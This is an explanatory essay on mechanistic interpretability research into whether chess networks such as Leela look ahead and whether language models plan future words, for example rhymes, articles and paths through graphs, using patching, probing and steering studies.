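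In the first test, activation patching, the team copied the hidden state of one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the normal run and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)). In the knight puzzle, patching h6 matters most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones. The effects at h6 and g6 are expected, since the boards differ at h6 and the knight move's final score depends on g6. But nothing in the network's design gives special importance to h4, where White's rook will land two moves later.

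Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle. Those averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to only 37%. (The shift from h6 to h4 to g6 isn't a sweep, because layers are not a time axis.)

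The second test concerns how information gets from h4 to g6. The network has 360 attention heads, which move information between squares. Patching one of them, head 12 in layer 12, had by far the largest effect. This head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In the knight puzzle, the relevant weight controls how much information g6 receives from h4. Setting the corresponding weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. This route therefore matters a great deal in some puzzles, but less in most.

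Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece. The team found 29 whose attention resembles a rook's moves, and similar heads for bishops and knights. Blocking the information that leaves h4 through the rook heads should hide the consequences of putting a rook there. The team ran this test only on puzzles that continue past the third move, which excludes the knight puzzle. The blocking lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

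The third test is a probe. Given the first move's landing square t₁, it estimates the third move's landing square t₃ by

P(t₃ = y | t₁) ∝ exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁),

where h_y is the hidden state of square y, and U and V are matrices the probe learns. In the knight puzzle, the probe is given g6 and should pick h4. A second probe then picks d4 as the square the rook comes from. On puzzles kept out of its training, the first probe reached 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network reached 15%.

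The random network is a weak baseline, because a trained network might describe the board in a form that makes the next moves easy to guess. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) uses stricter baselines to test an image model that plays chess by drawing its move. One of them is a description of the board with the correct first move already given. In predicting the opponent's reply, the best baseline had an average precision of 40.9%, compared with 47.8% for the model's own activity. The model's activity therefore helped, but most of the score was available without it. Leela may do better, but we can't assume that all 77 points between its 92% and the random network's score come from lookahead.

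The probe supports the content claim, and the two interventions support guidance, since damaging information on a future square changes the present choice. The edits to the Sokoban agents replaced one future with another, but neither intervention on Leela does this. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said subtracting the probe's direction from the hidden states often spoiled Leela's play, but so did random changes of similar size. The team had no result in which adding a direction made Leela choose a different move.

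### As far as the seventh move

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles. The abstract describes information "up to seven moves ahead", counting each side's moves separately, so the seventh move is the winning side's fourth turn. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, but still higher than for a random network.

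Cruz sorted puzzles by the squares where three successive moves land. The knight puzzle is a 112 because the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands elsewhere. In a 122, the last two moves share a square, and in a 123, all three squares differ. The attention head that links h4 to g6 mattered most in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. No single head had a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles. This fits the original results, which were stronger when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Such puzzles made up 83% of the team's selection, compared with 47% of the original collection.

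The dependence on position suggests specialised machinery that nonetheless isn't tied to one point in the line. If moves three, four and five follow the 112 pattern, the head seems to carry information from the fifth move's square too. It isn't obvious why a network that had memorised each combination separately would reuse a head in this way.

When the opponent's move (the second or fourth in the sequence) lands on a separate square, patching that square has little effect, even though probes can partly predict the move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may be too obvious to matter. Alternatively, the test may miss their effect because it measures only damage to the winning move, and erasing the opponent's best defence would not make that move look worse.

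### Lookahead or a well-stocked memory?

Three explanations are possible. Leela might run a general search, generating several lines, evaluating where each one leads and comparing them. It might look ahead along one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line fails. Or it might store many tactical patterns, each covering several moves.

A critic commenting on Jenner's LessWrong post *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, about the paper of the same name, argued that the network could be using learned patterns rather than looking ahead. It could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h column. With more examples, it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight that guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check. Such a network would also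 depend on whether h4 is available, so patching h4 would hurt it as much as it would hurt a network that looks ahead.

I think this objection is right about the patching result.

This objection is weaker against the attention head, which works across many positions, and Jenner relied on this in his answer. He sees a continuous range between memory and algorithm. A network's trick could work only for these exact squares, or also for their mirror image, or for any rook checkmate that a bishop might block. He places Leela somewhere in the middle and thinks most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. The critic replied that true lookahead should work even on combinations absent from the network's training, however broad its patterns are.

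| Experiment | General search | Lookahead along one line | Stored patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the third move's square | Choice suffers | Choice suffers | Choice suffers |
| Present a tactic missing from training, made of familiar moves | Should find it | Should find it if the first move looks promising | Should usually miss it |
| Add an unfamiliar defence to a known tactic | Should switch to the next-best line | Should drop the tactic, perhaps for a safe move | Should often play the tactic anyway |
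| Offer two winning lines and block one | Should take the other | May overlook the other | Depends on which patterns it knows |

The critic proposed a version of the second experiment. A researcher would train a network both to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but remove one kind of checkmate from the prediction examples only. If the network looks ahead, it could follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate. Jenner expected the network to succeed if the omitted kind was narrow and was less sure if it was broad. He also pointed out that success could come from the two tasks sharing most of the network, so the test might not show whether the network looks ahead.

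Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, ran a related test on a different searchless network. They trained it without any positions containing certain piece combinations, such as three white queens or two bishops on the same colour. The network then solved 54.7% of puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but only 14% were among the ten best according to the engine Stockfish. Those boards may have many good moves, so the 14% may understate how well the network played. The network can clearly apply what it knows to unfamiliar piece combinations. But the team did not remove tactics from the training data, so the puzzles could still have relied on familiar patterns.

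The critic also tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with one winning move. Leela chose the correct first move in slightly more than half of them. The network also estimates its chance of winning, which should be high if it has found the checkmate. But its estimate was only about 40% for the checkmate problems it solved, compared with about 30% for those it failed. Longer mates were also no harder for Leela than shorter ones, although they are normally harder for a search.

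Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural, without seeing why it works. His team had used the weak network to exclude such cases. On the team's own puzzles, disabling the layer-12 head also lowered Leela's estimated chance of winning, so the estimate does seem to depend on the future move in those positions. The two results can both be true, and Jenner himself thinks it plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

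### Solutions the network throws away

The same Leela network seems to find the winning move in some puzzles and then drop it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the hidden states from each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate, and a reliable search would not miss short checkmates.

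The team repeated all three of Jenner's tests on these puzzles and got similar results. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles. Cutting the link from the third move's square to the first move's square still lowered the winning move's remaining probability. So the network represented the third move, and this had some influence on its choice but didn't determine it.

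Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. Most of the winning moves begin a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the team changed the hidden states at layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had dropped. However, in a general set of puzzles, the same change let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore work partly by making the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles, rather than by recovering an answer it already had.

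A newer Leela network can miss a checkmate in one move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position where the network gave 28.8% to the mating queen move and 35.8% to a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn from g2, which has no bearing on the mate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. A search one move deep would find the mate with or without that pawn. This is a single position, but together with the dropped puzzles it makes a reliable general search unlikely. The evidence better fits lookahead that competes with other habits, or a large set of flexible patterns.

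### What one forced line leaves out

Jenner and colleagues had good reason to choose puzzles with one forced line. Suppose the opponent had two equally good replies, one best answered by a rook move to h4 and the other by a queen move to e8. A probe that has to predict a single square could be right only half the time, even if the network represented both lines perfectly. Patching h4 might also have little effect if the other line still won.

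But the same filter leaves the network few alternatives to compare, because only one first move wins, the reply is predictable, and Leela already prefers the right line. The tests look only for the winning line, so they can't distinguish a network that follows one future from a network that compares ten, since both would represent that line. Recording sweeps in a maze with one open arm would have the same limitation. Jenner's post accordingly claims lookahead but not search, and notes that the mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions.

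Cruz tested whether Leela looks ahead along alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves, A and B, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Corrupting the square of the third move in line B often made Leela more likely to begin line A, and corrupting line A's often had the opposite effect. So the later moves of both lines affect Leela's choice of first move.

This isn't yet evidence of a comparison, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to one. If A and B have equal scores and the patch lowers B's score by 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 73%, even though A's score hasn't changed. The network could process each line separately and select the higher score only at the output stage.

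Lin and colleagues found something close to this in the newer network. They broke its activity into many small features and listed the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature had a much larger effect on later features for the same move than on those for the other move. The network seems to process candidate moves in parallel, with little interaction between them.

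An informal test by Jenner's team comes closer to showing that Leela weighs alternatives. In a few positions with two ways to start a winning attack, Leela's estimated chance of winning stayed high when they disrupted one. When they disrupted both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Competition between moves for probability can't explain this, because the estimate is for the position as a whole. The result suggests that the network detects that either attack is enough. But the team set up these positions by hand and never published the result, because they had no easy way to find many more like them.

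## Do language models settle on future words before writing them?

Leela computes a whole move in one pass through its layers. A language model makes one pass for each token, and each pass can draw on the hidden states of the tokens before it. The model could therefore settle on a word well in advance and choose the words in between to lead up to it. It could also choose each word only when it gets there, using whatever information the earlier passes happened to compute. Both processes might produce the same text.

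### Reading later words from one hidden state

Early researchers tested only whether they could recover later words from a model's activity. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried this with single hidden states from GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer language model with 6 billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The team copied the hidden state of the word "in" into a second run of the model on an unrelated prompt. They had trained this prompt to draw out as much of the continuation as possible.

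At the best layer, the second run predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for guessing each token from the one before it. Middle layers worked best for the token after next, while the next token was easiest to recover from the last layer.

This is evidence that the hidden state carries information that helps predict later words, but only weak evidence that the model planned them. The second run also received the tokens in between, so its input already included "New" when it had to predict "York". The copied hidden state then passed through the model's remaining layers, so it might have held little more than which building the sentence was about, with later layers filling in the city.

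Text can be predictable without a plan, just as an agent's path can. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

### Preparation or by-product

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a model's hidden states contain information about later tokens. Suppose a model reads "Ana had 17 apples and bought 25 more. She now has". The token after "more" is a full stop, which the model can predict without the sum. If it already adds the numbers at "more", it is preparing for a later token, which Wu et al. call pre-caching. After "located in", by contrast, the model has to identify New York to write "New". That information also helps it write "York" later, as a by-product that they call a breadcrumb.

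Ordinary training adjusts the computation at each token to reduce errors at that token and at all the later tokens that draw on it. The information a model learns to store at a token may therefore be useful immediately or only later. Wu and colleagues stopped errors at later tokens from affecting how the model learned to process earlier ones. A model with this "myopic" training can still use earlier hidden states, but it never learns to store something solely because it will help later.

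They first tried a task that rewards preparation. At each position n, a small transformer received a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which was 0 or 1, and had to output

yₙ = zₙ · Σᵢ sin(10xₙ₋ᵢ) + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ,

where the sum runs over the previous ten numbers. With the switch off, the model just repeats the current number. With it on, the model needs ten sines at once, which is hard for a network with two layers unless it has worked out each sine when the number arrived.

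The ordinary models learned to compute and store sines before they were needed. They did so even when the switch was on at only 1% of positions, which gave a stored sine a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. At that setting, the ordinary model's error was 0.096, while the myopic model's was 1.10, barely better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

Ordinary text gave a different result. The team trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in both ways. Its average prediction error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. Myopic training therefore kept about 94% of the improvement that came from using earlier tokens (1.93 of 2.05 points). In a small model, nearly all of that improvement seems to be a by-product of the work the model does to predict each next token.

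The difference grew with size in a second family of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. An average over all tokens can also hide preparation that matters for only a few. Most words on a web page don't need to be known in advance, but the last word of a rhyming line is easier to reach if the rest of the line leads up to it.

### A rabbit at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

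To follow the computation, the team trained a second model to reproduce the work of Haiku's layers using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at any time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers found that important features were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "it" in "grab it" activated features for words with that sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the end of the second line, when features for the sound and the meaning came together.

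When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green", the model became likely to end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token they tried.

The planned word also affected the words before it. "Rabbit" features at the line break helped activate features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" and dropped the comparison. In another poem, the original second line ended in "the peaceful night". With "green" added, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", a complete line that leads naturally to the new ending. Across 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

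Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence of how the model normally works than adding "green", because the "rabbit" feature was already active. Adding "green" shows that the model can write a line leading to a word the researchers supply, which it might do even if it seldom chose a target word itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their method missed some or the model doesn't always plan. They also warn that they selected their examples from cases where the method worked.

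### One word ahead, and a whole line ahead

Hanna and Ameisen used this kind of evidence to define planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later (which they call forward planning) and to write earlier words that suit it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" in any case, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

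One study tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The best continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs some information about the noun before it writes the article. All five models were good at choosing "a" when it was right. The two smallest also chose "a" every time they should have chosen "an", and only the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right in more than 80% of cases.

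Hanna and Ameisen found that features for words such as "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger corrected many of the errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Changing the "accountant" feature while holding all the others fixed had a much weaker effect. The feature therefore works partly through other features, including some that promote the right article, and not only by favouring the token "an" directly.

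This is good evidence of planning, but only one word ahead. To test couplets, the team generated 985 first lines and changed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of each line. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time.

To test whether the intervention had also made the earlier words in the line fit the new rhyme better, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention. They then had the model complete each line with the intervention still on. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered line suited it no better than the original did.

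The features suggest this is because the rhyme has little influence for most of the second line. As the line nears its end, features that mark the end of a line of poetry direct the model's attention back to the first line, where it picks up the rhyme. In rare cases, the largest model had a feature for a particular word active slightly earlier, such as "night" before it wrote "in the night".

### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

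Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme from family A to family B, they averaged the hidden states at one position over 85 lines of each kind and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for B − average for A).

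They added this vector to a single token near the end of the first line and had the model write the second line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. For example, after a line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B would normally write that the house stood for years, "enduring every trick". Steered towards rhymes with "pain", it tended to write "enduring sun and rain", which also changes the words before the rhyme.

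To measure such differences, the team removed the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If "and stood for years, enduring every" makes "trick" likely even without "brick", the earlier words in the line set up its rhyme. In every model, these fragments produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering produced the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines produced theirs.

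But a line's topic can make a rhyming word likely even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "night", a second line about darkness or the moon would make "light" and "bright" likely. Steering reduces this problem because it changes the target rhyme while the first line stays the same. It may not remove the problem entirely, since a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" could encode their usual subjects as well as their sound.

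Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made the model write "an" less often and "a" more often before it reached the noun. They also asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 had been lost. Steering the question towards an answer of 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Inserting "is" by hand never produced "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But this was one of the best examples, and steering rarely changed the number in the other questions.

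Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, which seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding of little backward planning in couplets. Both teams tested Qwen3 14B, but Hanna and Ameisen kept their intervention on while the model finished the line, so it could still look up the new rhyme in the first line. This could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model had only those words to use. Their test is therefore better at detecting weak backward planning, but it doesn't show that the model relies on it much in normal use.

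### A rhyme the model holds but doesn't use

Haiku's planned words appeared at the line break, but Maar and colleagues could steer most models only at the last word of the first line. Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference by comparing where a probe can detect the rhyme with where patching changes it.

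Researchers trained probes to predict the last word of the second line from hidden states at different positions. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. As a check, similar probes were tested on ordinary text. When predicting eight tokens ahead, about the usual distance to the rhyme, these probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency.

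Ma and Rui then used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in either "fright" or "fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the line the model generated rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of patching all layers at one position.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
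|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Three of these models used almost none of the rhyme information at the line break, although probes could detect it there in the larger ones. The line break comes just after the rhyming word and can attend to it, so information about the sound may collect there without any later token using it. A researcher using only probes might have concluded that all the large models planned at the line break.

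In Gemma-3 27B, by contrast, patching one layer at a time showed that the last word affected the rhyme until about layer 30 of 62, and the line break affected it after that. At layer 33, patching the line break alone produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, which were enough to produce the new rhyme 57% of the time. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the true rates could be quite different. Maar and colleagues also found that the same model could still plan well when they blocked its attention to the line break but left the last word available, so its planning does not depend on the line break alone.

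The high rates for the last word show which word the model rhymes with, but not when it chooses the rhyme. Replacing "fright" with "fear" inside the network is much like changing the prompt, so a model that waits until the end of the second line and then looks back for a rhyme would respond the same way. The same limit applies to steering at the last word, so the evidence for planning in most of Maar's models depends on the changes to the words in between.

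Even the result at Gemma's line break doesn't show that the model has already chosen a word. Ma and Rui counted only whether the final word rhymed, and the line break could be carrying just the rhyme sound forward until the model writes the rhyme.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that adding a feature for "around" in Gemma 2 2B raised that word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when the feature was added at one particular token. The prompt already contained the whole line except its last word, and the effective token was the one just before the missing word. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of Haiku's planning site. A correction in July 2026 reports that the same change at the line break had no effect in either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. In these small models, the experiment shows how to change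 the next word, which does not require lookahead.

### Planning a bracket

Rhyme is an unusual constraint, so Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) also studied short programming tasks in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They counted a case as planning only if the model had a feature that promoted a specific future token. Suppressing that feature had to remove the future token from the output and change both the next token and at least one token in between. They called it improvisation if a feature affected its token only immediately before the model wrote it.

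The test was applied to 60 tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 couldn't be classified as either. It sometimes switched between planning and improvising within a task.

In one task, the program had to sort pairs by their second item, which Python indexes as 1. After writing "sorted(marks", the model added a comma, because it still had to specify which item to sort by. When the team suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. In another task, suppressing features for "2" made the model write a faulty recursive formula instead of a correct one containing (n+2).

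These examples meet the definition, but I find some of them less convincing than the rabbit example. In both tasks, the earliest feature that counted as planning was in the first layer, where the network has had only one chance to combine a word with its context. In the formula task, that feature was on the word "find" in the instructions, and I doubt the model could have settled on a formula by then. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that pass their test also promote unrelated tokens. Suppressing such a feature could change the program for reasons other than a planned "2".

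The team also gave the model Haiku's line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features met the test for planning, and features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. A model can therefore complete the same couplet with a sensible rhyme by improvising, so the quality of the line is poor evidence of how the model produced it.

### Is it the models or the definitions?

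The studies disagree partly because they set different tests for the same word, "planning".

| Study | Models | What the test required | Result for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A particular word at the line break that affects the rest of the line | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | A steerable rhyme, and a line that makes it more likely | Planning in every model, weaker in small ones |
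| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | A steerable rhyme, and a line better suited to the new one | The first part in larger models, little sign of the second |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | A rhyme that patching can change at the line break | Gemma-3 27B only |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | A particular word that affects earlier words | No planning in the one couplet tested |

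One difference between the studies is whether the model must hold a particular word or only a sound. Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit", whereas Maar and colleagues mostly steered whole families of rhymes. When they tried to make a model choose "night" over "light", or the reverse, they changed the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. A model that carries only the sound "-ight" through the line may not choose between "night" and "light" until the end. Such a model would pass Maar's test and fail Nainani's, so the two results need not contradict each other.

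Definitions don't fully explain the differing results, because Ma and Rui gave every model the same test and only one, Gemma-3 27B, used the line break. Size alone doesn't explain this either, since Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B are both larger. Within a family, larger models usually plan more, but the family and its training evidently matter too. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could also encourage planning, because a model trained on its own output has to continue from an early word even when that word leaves no good way to finish.

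How far ahead a language model plans also depends on the task, so it would be a mistake to assign a model a single planning distance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that hidden states mostly carried information about the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but about much later tokens in models trained to find paths.

I think the evidence best supports the view that planning one word ahead is common in capable models, and that in many models an upcoming rhyme influences a few words before it. There is good causal evidence that Haiku chooses a specific last word at the line break and builds the line around it. Gemma-3 27B also plans at the line break, but the evidence that it holds a specific word there is much weaker. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often the much stronger models of late 2026 plan this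 way.

### A destination without a route

At the line break, Haiku's "rabbit" features represent a word the model has not yet written, which satisfies the content claim. Suppressing them changes the line, so they also satisfy the guidance claim. The model does some computation too, since the sound leads to candidate words and the chosen word later leads to a comparison.

To perform a sweep, the model would have to represent the intermediate words while still at the line break, such as "hunger", then "like", then "starving", and use each to work out the next. The features that Lindsey and colleagues describe at the line break represent sounds and possible last words. "Rabbit" influences "like" only when the model is about to write "like". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line from every token of the second line but affect the output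 mainly near its end. Both models seem to work out the intermediate words as they write them.

The closest parallel in rats is a sweep on the Honeycomb maze that pointed towards a remembered goal without tracing a path the rat could take. The "rabbit" features likewise represent a word for the model's line to end on. The model also considered "habit" but didn't use it, which raises the separate question of whether models also represent continuations they don't write.

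Reading several future words in the right order from a model's hidden state would not show whether the model had planned them as a sequence. When Pal and colleagues gave GPT-J the words "Marty McFly from", they could read "Back to the Future" from a single hidden state. The four words come out in order because they are a film title, which the model could have stored as a unit. As with a series of moves, the test is whether changing one future word inside the model changes the later ones before the model has written any of them.

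## Do language models represent the path they do not take?

Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "habit" at the line break but ended its line with "rabbit". Similarly, a rat's sweeps alternate between the arm it will enter and the arm it won't. The sweeps down the arm it won't enter look most like deliberation. Sweeps down the chosen arm could just prepare the rat to run there, but preparation can't explain sweeps down an arm it doesn't enter. The closest equivalent in a language model is information the model holds, before it answers, about a continuation it doesn't choose.

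It is hard to test whether a model represents the path it does not take. When a probe predicts the words a model is about to write, a researcher can check the prediction against the output, but the unchosen path never appears there. The researcher therefore needs a task whose alternatives can be worked out independently, such as a maze described in words. But the prompt then describes the unchosen path too, so a probe may reconstruct the path from traces of that description.

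### Two routes to the same goal

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu, Baris Askin and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a path that the prompt describes but that misses the goal. They trained small transformers, the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, to find routes through a graph of numbered points. The prompt lists the graph's connections in random order, and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. A simplified prompt might be

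1 9, 7 2, 4 8, 9 5, 1 3, 8 6, 5 2, 1 4, 3 7:

The paths 1 9 5 2 and 1 3 7 2 are both correct. If the model writes the first, the second is the unused correct path. The decoy path, 1 4 8 6, starts at the same point and has the same length but ends somewhere else. The prompt lists the decoy's connections too, so a model that only stored the prompt should have as much information about the decoy as about the unused correct path.

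To compare the two, the researchers took the model's hidden states for the whole prompt, about 590,000 numbers for a short puzzle. A second network compressed them into one of 256 codes. It learned only to reconstruct the hidden states from the code, with no labels for the paths, so it had no incentive to solve the puzzle itself as a probe might. The team gave each short path a code in a similar way, then counted how often each prompt code occurred with each path code. From these counts they calculated the mutual information

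I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. If there were only two prompt codes and two path codes, all equally common, and they always matched, it would be 1 bit. If they matched three times out of four, it would be 0.19 bits, and if they matched half the time, zero.

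The team then divided the mutual information for the unused correct path by that for the decoy, using only puzzles the model had solved. They did this for models with ordinary next-token training and for models that also learned to predict the token after next.

| Training | Ratio, short paths | Puzzles solved | Ratio, long paths | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
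| Next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the hidden states are more strongly related to the unused correct path than to the decoy. Storing the prompt can't explain this difference, so the model must have processed the graph enough to distinguish routes that reach the goal from routes that don't.

The size of the ratio is harder to interpret. A ratio of 7.6 could come from 0.76 bits against 0.1, or from 0.0076 bits against 0.001. One of 256 codes can carry at most 8 bits, but identifying the two middle points of a single short path takes more than 9, because there are 26 × 25 = 650 possibilities. No code could therefore identify both correct paths, and the measure reflects a tendency across many puzzles. The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 also doesn't show how quickly information about the unused path declines with length, because the two ratios are on different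 scales. For long paths, the team calculated the mutual information for each middle point separately and took the average.

### Working back from the goal

Both correct paths end at point 2, and the decoys don't. A model that started at point 2 and traced the connections backwards would reach 5 and 9 along one route and 7 and 3 along the other, but never 8. Its hidden states would contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy, even if the model never compared the two routes as options.

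Small transformers seem to solve such puzzles backwards. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that when they succeed, their attention concentrates on the points between the target and the start, in backward order. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a similar mechanism on graphs with several arms that meet at a centre. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a hint of backward solving in their own models, whose hidden states across an entire short prompt carried more information about the second middle point than the first.

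A network may also encode every branch as part of a general search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) presents evidence that transformers trained to find paths search from all points at once. The hidden state for each point contains the set of points reachable from it, and each layer can double the size of these sets by merging them. Information about an unused branch would then be a by-product of searching the whole graph.

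The model also hasn't quite rejected the path it doesn't take. Every answer starts with point 1, so at the end of the prompt the model only has to write "1". It chooses between 9 and 3 one token later, and because both are correct, training doesn't push it to rule either out beforehand. This is like a T-maze with equal amounts of food in both arms. If the model had to find the better of two routes, the experiment would come closer to testing whether it still represents an option after finding it worse.

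Some models go through several hidden steps before they answer, which makes an unused path easier to follow. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) studies models that search a graph by feeding a hidden vector back in as input instead of writing a word. It compares the vector after each step with the model's representation of every point on the graph. The vector was more similar to points reachable within that many moves than to more distant ones, and most similar to those at the edge of the search. This looks like a sweep down all the arms at once, moving one point further at each step.

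*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), however, examined more than 1,000 examples from a similar model and found that it settled on its final answer early instead of exploring several paths in parallel. Training may explain the difference. In other work the paper cites, models trained from scratch to reason in hidden vectors searched in parallel, but models first trained in the ordinary way and then adapted did not. Ustaomeroglu's models also learned their puzzle from scratch, so the result may not apply to a general-purpose language model.

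### Other answers that a model might have given

Researchers have also looked for unused options in general-purpose models by rerunning the model many times from the middle of an answer. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 3B a problem about a book that makes a 10% profit when it sells for 27.50. The model had to find the profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model worked out the cost correctly, then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered "3% loss".

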